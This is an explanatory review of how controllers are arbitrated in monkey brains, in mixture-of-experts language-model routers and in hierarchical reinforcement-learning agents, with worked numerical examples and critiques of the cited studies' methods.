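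| Group | Monkeys | Picture blocks | Side blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6 | 0.044 | −0.030 |
| Amygdala lesions | 4 | 0.011 (not significant) | −0.003 (not significant) |
| Ventral striatum lesions | 3 | −0.054 | −0.074 |

In healthy monkeys, the weight moved faster towards the controller that was right for the block. After amygdala lesions, its speed did not differ reliably between the two directions. After striatal lesions, it moved faster towards the action-based controller in both kinds of block. In the model, this last result arises because striatal lesions, unlike amygdala lesions, reduced the baseline strength of stimulus signals relative to action signals. In simulations, reducing that relative strength was enough to bias the weight towards the action-based controller.

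The amygdala lesions instead lowered the weight at the start of each block, before any adjustment for signal strength. In the harder task, this starting weight averaged 0.37 in healthy monkeys, 0.28 after striatal lesions and 0.18 after amygdala lesions. In simulations that started from 0.18, the difference between the two directions largely disappeared, even though the rule for updating the weight was unchanged. Amygdala lesions may therefore lower the starting weight without damaging the updating mechanism.

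A low starting weight might sometimes help. In some simulations, a monkey that relied partly on the less useful action-based controller explored more, and so noticed sooner that the better picture had changed. This could explain why amygdala damage improved performance after a reversal in other experiments.

Woo and colleagues conclude that the amygdala is "not required for arbitration per se", because a changing weight still explained the lesioned monkeys' choices better than a fixed one. They think the amygdala may help set the starting balance or retain which controller is correct, perhaps through its connections with the prefrontal cortex. Each group had three to six monkeys, so one unusual animal could have a large effect on the results. The amygdala lesions also made choices less sensitive to both kinds of value, so they affected more than arbitration.

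This weight is also hard to call arbitration because the best of the four reliability measures that the researchers compared, the value each controller gave to the chosen option, is one of those that are hard to separate from signal strength. Chosen value can be a better guide to reliability than recent prediction errors. Suppose the stimulus-based controller correctly values a picture at 0.8, the action-based controller values its side at 0.5, and the monkey happens to get no reward. The prediction errors are 0.8 and 0.5 in size, so a rule based on recent errors would penalise the better controller, while a rule based on chosen values would still favour it. The weight carries over from one trial to the next, so it reflects more than the strength of the current proposal, but it may reflect little more than the strength of past ones.

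### Selection without an arbitrator

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney argued in 1999 that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, act as a central switch for behaviour. Many brain systems can prompt an action, but they share one body, so something has to prevent them from moving it in incompatible ways.

The switch works by disinhibition, which means releasing an action by removing the signal that blocks it. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire continuously and inhibit the areas that would start a movement. Each possible action has its own channel through the striatum. Strong input to a channel excites its striatal neurons, which silence the output neurons blocking that action. Meanwhile, the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, excites output neurons across all the channels, so actions with weaker input remain blocked.

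A switch like this is a separate component but not an arbitrator, because it selects actions by the strength of the signals supporting them and does not track how accurate each controller has been. If the planner and the habit system support the same action, their signals can add together.

Neurons can also settle a competition by inhibiting one another, with no central switch. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* (Mysore and Kothari) describes mutual inhibition as a common feature of models of selection. Suppose two groups of neurons receive inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, and each reduces the other's activity by 0.8 times its own. They settle at about 0.78 and 0.28, so a difference of 0.1 in the inputs becomes a difference of 0.5 in the outputs. If the factor is 0.9, the weaker group's activity falls to zero and the stronger group settles at 1.0. Like a steep choice rule, such a circuit can turn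 a small change in one signal into a complete change in behaviour.

Other models describe selection as a race in which support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. For example, support from habit might start immediately and grow by 2 units per second, while support from planning starts after 0.4 seconds and grows by 4 units per second. With a threshold of 1 unit, habit wins, taking 0.5 seconds to planning's 0.65. With a threshold of 2, planning wins, taking 0.9 seconds to habit's 1. So a brain region that only made the animal more cautious, by raising the threshold, could appear to shift control to the planner. Mysore and Kothari note that researchers do not know how neural circuits set such thresholds.

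These contests could favour the more reliable controller even if no part of the brain monitors reliability. An uncertain planner might send a weaker signal or take longer to reach a conclusion, and would then lose more often. In that case, the prefrontal activity that tracks reliability might reflect how well the controllers are doing without determining how much influence each one has.

Mutual inhibition and races between controllers require signals that the circuit can compare on a common scale. Kim and colleagues found such a signal in their scans of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity followed a weighted combination of the values from planning and the stored values. The controllers' outputs may be combined there, but the scans don't show whether an arbitrator had set the weights beforehand.

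### A test that could separate the hypotheses

The two hypotheses are partly compatible, because an arbitrator could adjust the signals that enter a contest between controllers. They differ on whether anything besides the strength and timing of those signals affects which controller wins. To test this, an experimenter would have to change a controller's reliability without changing its current proposal.

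For example, a player could learn one part of a game thoroughly and then spend a few minutes in another part where the planner's forecasts keep failing. When the player returns to the first part, the planner's forecasts and the stored values for the familiar choice should be unchanged. The reliability rule predicts less planning for a while, because the planner's recent errors still lower its estimated reliability, whereas a contest based only on current signals predicts no change.

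The experimenter would also need recordings to confirm that the planner's signal was as strong and fast as before, since a run of failures might weaken it. Recordings from single neurons, like those Miranda and colleagues made in monkeys, would suit this better than scans. If planning decreased even though the signal was unchanged, something other than the proposals would be affecting the choice.

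Silencing the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex during the same test could then show whether it is the arbitrator. If it is, the planner's failures in other parts of the game should no longer reduce planning in the familiar part, while each controller should still work normally when tested alone. If planning still decreases, the brain must be adjusting the weight in another region.

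## How does a mixture-of-experts network choose its experts?

A mixture-of-experts network has a separate, built-in arbitrator, while neuroscientists are still looking for one in the brain. The network's arbitrator is the router (called the gate in older work), whose scores for each input determine which experts run and how much each contributes. Researchers can record every score, so they don't have to infer each expert's weight from behaviour. The experts are controllers only in a loose sense, because in a language model each one computes an addition to the residual stream at one layer rather than a next word.

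### Gates and responsibilities

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to stop different subtasks from interfering with each other inside a single network. They gave the same input to several small expert networks, each of which produced a complete answer. A gate turned its own scores, x, into proportions that sum to one:

p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

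The training rule then has to decide which expert should learn from each example. Earlier designs compared the right answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues judged each expert's answer separately. If e_i is the distance between expert i's answer and the correct one, that expert's share of the credit, usually called its responsibility, is

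h_i = p_i exp(−e_i²/2) / Σ_j p_j exp(−e_j²/2)

Suppose the gate gives two experts 0.5 each, and their answers are off by 1 and 2. The exponentials of minus half the squared errors are 0.607 and 0.135, so the responsibilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, explains this as Bayes' rule. The gate's proportion is the prior probability that an expert suits this input, and the responsibility is that probability updated once the correct answer is known.

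Responsibilities train both the experts and the gate. Each expert corrects its own error in proportion to its responsibility, so in this example the better expert makes a correction of 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 and the worse one 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. The gate's scores move in proportion to h_i − p_i, which is +0.32 for the better expert and −0.32 for the worse one. If the gate's equal proportions had set the experts' corrections instead, the worse expert would have made the larger one, and the two would have specialised more slowly.

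Calculating a responsibility requires the correct answer, which is available only during training. After training, the gate has only the input, so its proportions are a learned prediction of which expert will do well on that kind of input.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on recordings of four vowels, training it on 50 speakers and testing it on 25 others. Each expert could only draw one straight line between classes. The mixtures of experts classified 90% of the new speakers' vowels correctly. Conventional networks of similar size were equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. Typically, one expert learned to separate one pair of easily confused vowels, and one or two others separated the second pair. The system stopped using the remaining experts, whether it had started with four or eight.

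### The modern sparse layer

In a large language model, a mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer layer's feed-forward network. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that appears in many of these studies, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every layer runs eight of its experts per token. The model therefore uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token.

The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It then applies a softmax to those k scores to get weights, and adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to the residual stream.

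Take three experts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let k be 2. The layer drops the third expert. The exponentials of the other two scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so their weights are 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27. If the first expert outputs 4 at some position in the vector and the second outputs −2, the layer adds 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2) = 2.38 there. (Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before dropping any, which would give weights of 0.67 and 0.24.)

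This method combines a hard selection with a weighted mixture. Because the selection comes first, the layer avoids running the other experts, as in the second of Sripada's two designs. The method also counts as arbitration, because the weights depend on the token's vector and not on how strongly each expert responds. An expert with a very large output still has a large effect on the sum, but it can't raise its own weight.

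### Learning from one route at a time

In the 1991 system, every expert answered every training case, so the gate could learn by comparing them all. A sparse layer saves computation by running only some of its experts on each token, so it can't make that full comparison. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training raises the score of an expert that ran if its output would improve the prediction relative to the layer's current mixture, while experts that did not run get no signal from the prediction. If the layer chooses eight experts from 128, each token tests only one of about 1.4 trillion possible combinations.

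To test whether routers choose well, Yoon and colleagues collected correct solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each token, they compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts, recording the probability each set gave to the solution's next token.

For about 79% of tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered, because nearly every set gave the right token a probability above 90%. For the hardest 7% of tokens, the router's set gave the right token an average probability of 40%, while the best of the 33 sets gave it 61%. The router's set was the best one for only 0.8% of these hardest tokens, less often than the 3% expected from a random pick.

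Those figures exaggerate how poorly the router chooses. The researchers identified the best set of experts by checking against the correct token, which a router can't do. They also generated the alternatives by adding noise to the router's scores, so the original choice would tend to rank somewhere in the middle. Stronger evidence comes from retraining only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on comparisons between routes. This changed how often two models solved competition problems within a given number of attempts. At least some of the errors therefore came from the choice of experts rather than from the limits of the experts themselves.

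### Keeping every expert busy

The unused experts did little harm in the vowel task, but in a large model they would waste most of the parameters. An expert that the router selects often early in training gets more practice, improves and is sent still more tokens, while the others continue to perform poorly. Large models also spread their experts over many chips, so if one expert receives far more tokens than the rest, the other chips have to wait for it.

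The older remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give the usual form:

penalty = α Σ_i f_i P_i

Here P_i is expert i's average score, and f_i is the number of tokens it received divided by its fair share. If four experts each have an average score of 0.25 and receive their fair share of the tokens, the sum is 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1. If every token goes to the first expert and its average score is 0.7, f is 4 for that expert and 0 for the others, so the sum rises to 2.8. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of busy experts.

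But an expert may receive many tokens because it is the right one for them. The penalty then works against accurate prediction. If the penalty's weight, α, is too small, the router rarely uses most of the experts, but if it is too large, the model's predictions get worse.

Wang, Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with an adjustable bias, b, for each expert. The layer picks the experts with the highest score plus bias, but calculates their weights from the scores alone. After each batch of training text, the method lowers the bias of every overloaded expert and raises the bias of every underused one by the same small fixed amount, typically 0.001. The table adds invented biases to the earlier example.

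| Expert | Score | Weight without biases | Bias | Score plus bias | Weight with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.73 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Second | 1 | 0.27 | −0.4 | 0.6 | not run |
| Third | 0 | not run | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.12 |

The second expert suits this token better than the third, but it isn't selected because it has been chosen too often. The third expert runs instead, with a weight of only 0.12, because the bias affects which experts are selected but not how much weight they get.

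In models with 3 billion parameters, biases reduced the load on the busiest expert from 52% above average to 4% above. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also fell slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92. The biases depend on earlier batches because a bias based on the current text would let later words affect how the model processes earlier ones, leaking information about the words it is supposed to predict.

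Developers still combine the two methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of Chinese models, describes using biases together with a slight penalty that prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. Which expert processes a word can also depend partly on how engineers arranged the chips. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier DeepSeek-V2 separately balanced the load on experts, on devices and on communication between devices. Experts on the same device can have unequal loads as long as the devices' totals are similar.

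### What the router can read

Soon after the 1991 paper, Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that how experts divide a task depends strongly on what information the gate receives. A modern router receives the token's whole vector but can use only a small part of it, because its score for each expert is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. With 64 experts, the scores can depend on at most 64 independent directions. OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts, uses vectors with 2,048 dimensions, so at least 1,984 independent directions, about 97% of the total, have no effect on the router's scores.

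Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, used this fact to split the vector into two parts. For example, if the vector is (3, 5) and the router's weights for the second number are all zero, then (3, 0) is the part visible to the router and (0, 5) is the blind part. Changing the 5 to 500 would not alter any score, although the chosen experts would still receive the new number. In a real model the two parts don't line up with single positions in the vector, so the researchers found them with singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking down a matrix. They applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters.

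They then trained probes on each part to predict which expert would get the highest score.

| Part of the vector | Top expert in the same layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

Some of these results follow from how the split is defined. The visible part fully determines the scores, so a probe should predict the current choice from it almost perfectly, and the 99% accuracy shows only that the split was done correctly. The blind part, by definition, cannot affect the choice in its own layer. A probe still predicted that choice from the blind part 67% of the time, which was possible only because the two parts carry related information.

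The information that drives a router's choice in one layer predicts little about the choice in the next layer, but the information that the router cannot read predicts it fairly well. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer's experts turn this unread information into a form that the next router can read.

They also found that the blind part held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position in the text. The blind part contains nearly all of the dimensions, but its size cannot fully explain this result, because the gap between the two parts was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last ones.

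Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, because the scores are weighted sums, tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores, if the vectors differ only in directions that don't affect the scores. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that a balancing penalty trains the router to ignore features that all the tokens share, because those features would push every token towards the same experts. The researchers saw this effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with such a penalty, but not in a model balanced with biases. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it suggests that load balancing can affect which features a router responds to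 as well as where it sends tokens.

In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based only on which token it is, regardless of context. Routing in these layers therefore doesn't use any learned estimate of which expert is better.

### Paths through several layers

The expert chosen in a single layer identifies a token only coarsely, because each expert receives thousands of different tokens. Ye and colleagues therefore followed each token's top expert through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Each layer has 32 experts, so a token could take about 35 trillion paths through the nine layers.

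Tokens that shared a path often had related meanings but no spelling in common. One path grouped the English word "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea, and another grouped "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in computer code.

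A label with so many possible values will produce tight groups almost regardless of what it measures. To find out where the structure came from, the researchers clustered tokens separately by the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector, using the same number of clusters each time. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases. Groups based on the visible part brought together different words with a similar function, and ten tokens sampled from one of these groups included 4.3 distinct tokens on average. Groups based on the blind part were mostly repetitions of one word, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens per sample, compared with 1.4 for the whole vector.

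This supports the claim that routing follows function more than surface form, at least in the middle layers. The evidence would be stronger if the visible part of the vector were compared with random parts of the same size, because discarding most of the dimensions might by itself make a word's identity harder to recover.

### What do experts specialise in?

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert specializes in a subject such as medicine or law, as the name suggests, or handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then used a language model to write a short description of each feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

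If an expert had a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. They fell into 11.3 clusters on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while features drawn at random would cover about 16.6. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but much closer to a random collection than to a single topic. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. The figure for chance assumes clusters of equal size. If some were much larger than others, random features would cover fewer clusters, and the experts would be even closer to chance.

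Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such combinations. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute. A small batch of text covers few topics, so a router that has to spread the batch over all the experts must send parts of the same topic to different ones.

They then tested whether people could understand the routing. One language model described each expert from its features, and a second used the description to predict which new passages the router would send to that expert. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share that were right with the share of the expert's passages they caught. In gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored 0.49, against 0.30 for a list of the expert's most frequent tokens. Because 15% of the passages went to the expert, always predicting yes would score 0.26, so the token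 lists barely helped. The descriptions did clearly better but left many of the router's choices unexplained.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They tested how well single neurons could detect 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense layers, which run in full for every token. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. It also held when they compared OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, with a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

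The comparison somewhat favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it, which makes some distinctions easier, and they picked the best expert in each model from many candidates. But their conclusion about neurons can be true even if RouterInterp is right about routing, because an expert could have one clean neuron for C code and another for spices.

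The two studies disagree more directly about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their descriptions. Those scores aren't comparable with 0.49, because half of the test passages were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67. The positive passages were also ones in which the expert had an especially large effect on the residual stream. On Lasy and colleagues' own test, the same kind of description scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, where 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

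Both sets of results would make sense if many experts contributed strongly to one task and weakly to many others. Examples chosen for their large effects would reveal the main task, while a test covering all the tokens an expert receives would also include the minor ones.

### Specialisation inside and across experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation in individual neurons instead. They tested six models on text that included mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, and measured how much each neuron added to the residual stream, accounting for its expert's routing weight. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text.

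Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets. So the models have neurons for particular subjects, but these neurons are spread over experts that also serve other subjects.

Some experts held more than their share of the neurons that were important for only one subject, and the router tended to send those experts more text on that subject. Typical correlations fell from between 0.37 and 0.67 to between 0.16 and 0.38 when the researchers corrected for how often each expert ran. This result helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers can find experts that run more often on medical text by counting how often each one runs, but they will see that these are not medical experts if they examine everything the experts do.

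Removing experts tests more directly whether these preferences matter. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that ran mostly for one language, and prevented the router from choosing them. When they blocked the Swahili experts in the early layers, accuracy on mathematics problems in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking them in the middle layers reduced it to 48.0%, and in the late layers to 20.4%. Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect.

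The same intervention barely affected Spanish or English. Although English and Chinese had the most experts of their own, blocking the English experts in the early layers reduced English accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.0%. A router's strong preference for an expert therefore doesn't show that the expert is necessary, since others may work equally well. For Swahili, the experiment shows that the experts were necessary, but not that they handled only Swahili.

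### Choosing without a record of errors

Brain models that weigh controllers by reliability need a running record of each controller's mistakes, which a standard router doesn't keep. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the router's scores depend only on the current token's vector, with no term for recent prediction errors or for how precise each expert has been. The balancing biases do carry information from one batch to the next during training, but they reflect how often each expert runs, not how accurate it is.

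The router chooses before any expert in the layer has computed anything, so it can't compare the experts' answers or how uncertain those answers are. The closest thing it has to a measure of uncertainty is how evenly its scores are spread across the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers gave more even scores to text with its words shuffled or reversed. More even scores only make the experts' weights more equal, though, and the layer still runs the same number of experts.

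Accuracy influences the router through training, when better predictions raise the scores of the experts that produced them. Once training ends, that influence is fixed in the router's parameters. If an engineer damaged one expert in a trained model and ran the same text through the model again, the router in that layer would send the expert the same tokens with the same weights, because the router's input doesn't depend on that expert's output. An arbitrator that tracked reliability would start to shift weight away from the damaged expert after a few bad predictions.

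## How do hierarchical agents pass control between skills?

A hierarchical agent chooses a skill, called an option in reinforcement learning, and lets it run for many steps, whereas a standard router chooses experts for every token. The agent's designer therefore also has to decide when a running skill should give up control. Engineers have based that decision on the skills' values, a separately trained switch, or each controller's past accuracy.

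### What an option specifies

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by the situations in which it may start, a policy that gives the probability of each action, and the probability of stopping in each situation it reaches. In one example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open.

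A robot is in a corridor of seven squares, with a charger on square 1 and a door on square 7. It has two options.

| | Go to the door | Go to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| May start on | Squares 1 to 6 | Squares 2 to 7 |
| Policy | Step right | Step left |
| Probability of stopping | 1 on square 7, 0 elsewhere | 1 on square 1, 0 elsewhere |

When the robot is on square 3, a higher-level policy picks the option "go to the door". The option moves the robot right to square 4, where the option's probability of stopping is 0, so the robot moves right again. After four steps, the robot reaches the door on square 7, the option stops, and the higher-level policy chooses again. If the option had a 0.1 probability of stopping on each of squares 4, 5 and 6, the robot would reach the door without the option stopping early 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

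On square 5, this robot steps right under one option and left under the other. The higher-level policy chose between the options several steps earlier, so no controllers compete on square 5. An observer who recorded only positions and moves might wrongly conclude that two controllers were competing there.

Ordinary actions count as options that last exactly one step, so a higher-level policy can choose between "step left" and "go to the door". Sutton and colleagues also allow an option to depend on everything that has happened since it began, so it can stop after 20 steps, for example.

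An agent that commits to an option follows it until it ends, even if another option becomes better. If the battery runs low on square 5, for example, the robot still continues to the door. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by interrupting options partway. At each step, it compares Q, the value of continuing the current option, with V, the value of choosing again. V is the average value of the available options, weighted by how likely the agent is to pick each. If Q is lower than V, the agent stops the option.

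### Learning when to stop

Designers at first wrote options by hand or gave the agent subgoals to reach. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, introduced a method that learns the options' policies and stopping probabilities together, from the task's reward alone. The designer specifies only how many options there are. After each step, training changes the current option's probability of stopping in the new situation according to

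change in stopping probability ∝ V − Q

Suppose the battery is low on square 5, where going on to the door is worth 0.6 and going to the charger is worth 0.8. If the robot picks the charger 90% of the time, V is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. When the robot is heading to the door, V − Q is +0.18, so training makes it more likely to stop that skill on square 5. When it is heading to the charger, V − Q is −0.02, so training makes stopping slightly less likely. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes Q − V as the current option's advantage over the expected value of switching.

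The agent uses value comparisons only for learning. When it acts, it uses the stopping probability it has learned for that situation, much as a router's scores reflect which experts helped during earlier training.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where a third of all moves failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in one of the rooms. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options recovered faster than two kinds of agent without them. The options also tended to stop near doorways, although the researchers had not specified doorways as useful stopping points.

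In the video game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other for moving down. With eight options, agents outscored the original deep Q-network, which had no options, in three of four Atari games.

### Two ways for options to collapse

Training for reward alone doesn't favor options that last, because an agent that reconsiders at every step can do anything a committed agent can. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options trained this way tend to disappear in the long run.

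If the agent always picks the option with the highest value, V equals that value, so V − Q is never negative. The update rule can then raise the probability of stopping but can't lower it. Agents usually make some random choices, which lower V slightly, but even the best option then has only a small advantage.

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by giving the current option a bonus of 0.01 in the comparison. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified such a bonus as a cost of deliberation. Choosing an option takes computation, they argue, while running one takes very little, so each switch should cost the agent a small amount, η. The rule becomes

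change in stopping probability ∝ V − Q − η

Suppose the door is now worth 0.79 and the charger 0.80, the agent always picks the better option when it chooses, and η is 0.02. For a robot already heading for the door, the net gain from stopping to choose again is 0.80 − 0.79 − 0.02 = −0.01, so training favours carrying on. For a robot heading for the charger, the net gain is −0.02, so it also carries on. Two robots on the same square with the same values therefore go in opposite directions, each keeping the option it started with.

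Multiplying every reward by five would widen the gap between the two options to 0.05, and the robot heading for the door would learn to switch. Harb and colleagues found that the same cost had less effect in games with larger returns. Higher stakes also reduce the effect of a given cost in the cost–benefit rule for planning.

Without a switching cost, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100% in the Atari experiments, so every option lasted one step. With a cost, an agent playing Amidar, a game set on a grid of paths, kept one option along each stretch of path and ended it mostly at intersections. The cost affected scores less consistently. The table compares the scores of agents without a cost to those of the best and worst of nine versions that had one.

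| Game | No switching cost | Best with a cost | Worst with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 285 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 8,700 | 700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 182 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 0 |

The best of the nine versions with a switching cost beat the agent without one in every game, but picking the best version after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit. Small changes in the cost also had large and irregular effects. In Asterix, under one way of counting the cost, the agent scored 8,700 points with a cost of 0.025 and 2,450 with a cost of 0.030. The experiment clearly shows that a switching cost makes options last longer, but the evidence that longer options improve play is weaker.

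The opposite failure is a single option that does everything. If one option's policy is flexible enough to solve the whole task, the agent has no reward incentive to use a second. A penalty for switching doesn't help and may make the problem worse, since a large enough penalty makes it best never to switch. The agent needs some other incentive to divide the task.

### A learned switch in a residual stream

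Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for that reason in a network that had already learned from demonstrations. They trained a base model to predict the next action of agents pursuing goals, without telling it the goals. They then froze it and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to act on the base model's residual stream.

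One task used a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. The agent had to visit colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the attempt. The demonstrations joined three of four fixed pairs of colours, such as 0-1 then 4-5 then 2-3. The test required six pairs in a row, and none of its five transitions between pairs appeared in the listed training tasks. The other task used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had to visit four coloured areas in order by controlling the torque on eight joints. In both tasks, the agent received a reward only for completing the whole sequence.

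Before adding the metacontroller, the researchers used probes to read the demonstrator's current subgoal from the base model's residual stream. The probes became more accurate as evidence accumulated during an episode. The researchers also learned one steering matrix for each subgoal. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but they multiplied the matrix by the current activations and added the result, so the addition changed with the situation. When they switched the matrices on by hand in the right order, the model completed the new, longer sequences with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle layer.

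The metacontroller replaces the human hand. At each step it proposes a new code, from which it builds a steering matrix, and a switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1:

code in use = β × new code + (1 − β) × previous code

β is the weight given to the new code when it is blended with the previous one. If the previous code is 0.2 at some position and the new one is 1.0, a β of 0.05 gives 0.24 and keeps the old skill almost intact, while a β of 0.95 gives 0.96 and nearly replaces it. Training adjusted the metacontroller to improve the base model's predictions of the demonstrated actions, while a penalty limited how much information its codes could carry.

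Kobayashi and colleagues did not reward the metacontroller for switching rarely, yet β settled close to 0 or 1 and rose almost exactly when the demonstrators changed subgoals. The information penalty helped produce this pattern, probably because an ignored code needs to carry no information, so keeping a skill incurs little penalty. During this training, however, the metacontroller had access to the whole episode, including the future. For the test, the researchers replaced the part that proposes codes with a policy that had access only to the past, and trained that policy by reward. The policy chose a new code only when β crossed a threshold.

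The comparison covered 30 runs of each method. The full method learned to complete the test sequences at a high rate, while all four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- Fine-tuning the base model's actions by reward, as developers do with language models, failed because random sampling completed the task only about once in a million attempts.
- CompILE, an earlier method that also finds skills in unlabelled demonstrations, stayed near zero.
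- A metacontroller that had to switch at every step began with a relatively high success rate but did not improve enough to solve the task. With so many choices per episode, it is hard to work out which of them earned the reward.
- A metacontroller that trained together with the base model, instead of acting on a frozen one, also stayed near zero.

The last of these is a clear case of one option doing everything. For most strengths of the information penalty, the jointly trained system switched only once, at the very start. A base model that is still training can learn to handle the whole sequence under one code, whereas a frozen one already represents separate subgoals, so the metacontroller predicts better if it switches between them. Freezing the base model therefore encouraged switching, which a switching cost can't do.

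Both tasks were built from separate subgoals, which suits a method for finding them, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the advantage needs testing in larger models and less controlled settings. The switching unit also stayed fixed during the reward phase, so the agent could learn from reward which skill should come next, but not when a skill should end. The base model represented subgoals on its own, but the switch that chose among them was added, so the experiment doesn't show that such networks develop a switch themselves.

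### Agents with an arbitrator copied from the brain

Other engineers have copied the reliability rule directly. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built simulated robots whose two controllers each store a table of action values. The combined value of an action is a weighted mixture, and the weight on the model-based table is

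P(model-based) = χMB / (χMB + χMF + ε)

Here χ is a controller's reliability, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. To find χ, the agent counts how many of a controller's n prediction errors have been close to zero. If that number is m,

χ = m(n + 1) / (n − m)

If 8 of the planner's first 10 errors are close to zero, its reliability is 8 × 11 / 2 = 44. If 5 of the model-free controller's 10 errors are close to zero, its reliability is 5 × 11 / 5 = 11. The weight on the model-based values is then 44 / (44 + 11) = 0.8.

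Shan and colleagues say that recalculating the weight at every step allows fast adaptation, but the formula does not discount old results. If the planner then fails ten times in a row while the other controller stays right half the time, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4. It falls only to 0.79 if those failures come after 1,000 steps with the same success rates. The brain models avoid this problem because old errors fade from their running estimates.

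The planner, too, differs from the one in most brain models. After each real move, it replays two remembered moves to update its table. When the robot has to act, the planner looks up the result, so arbitration saves no planning time then. The planner's reliability also depends on how well it predicts the robot's next position, so one with an accurate map but poorly updated values would still get a high weight.

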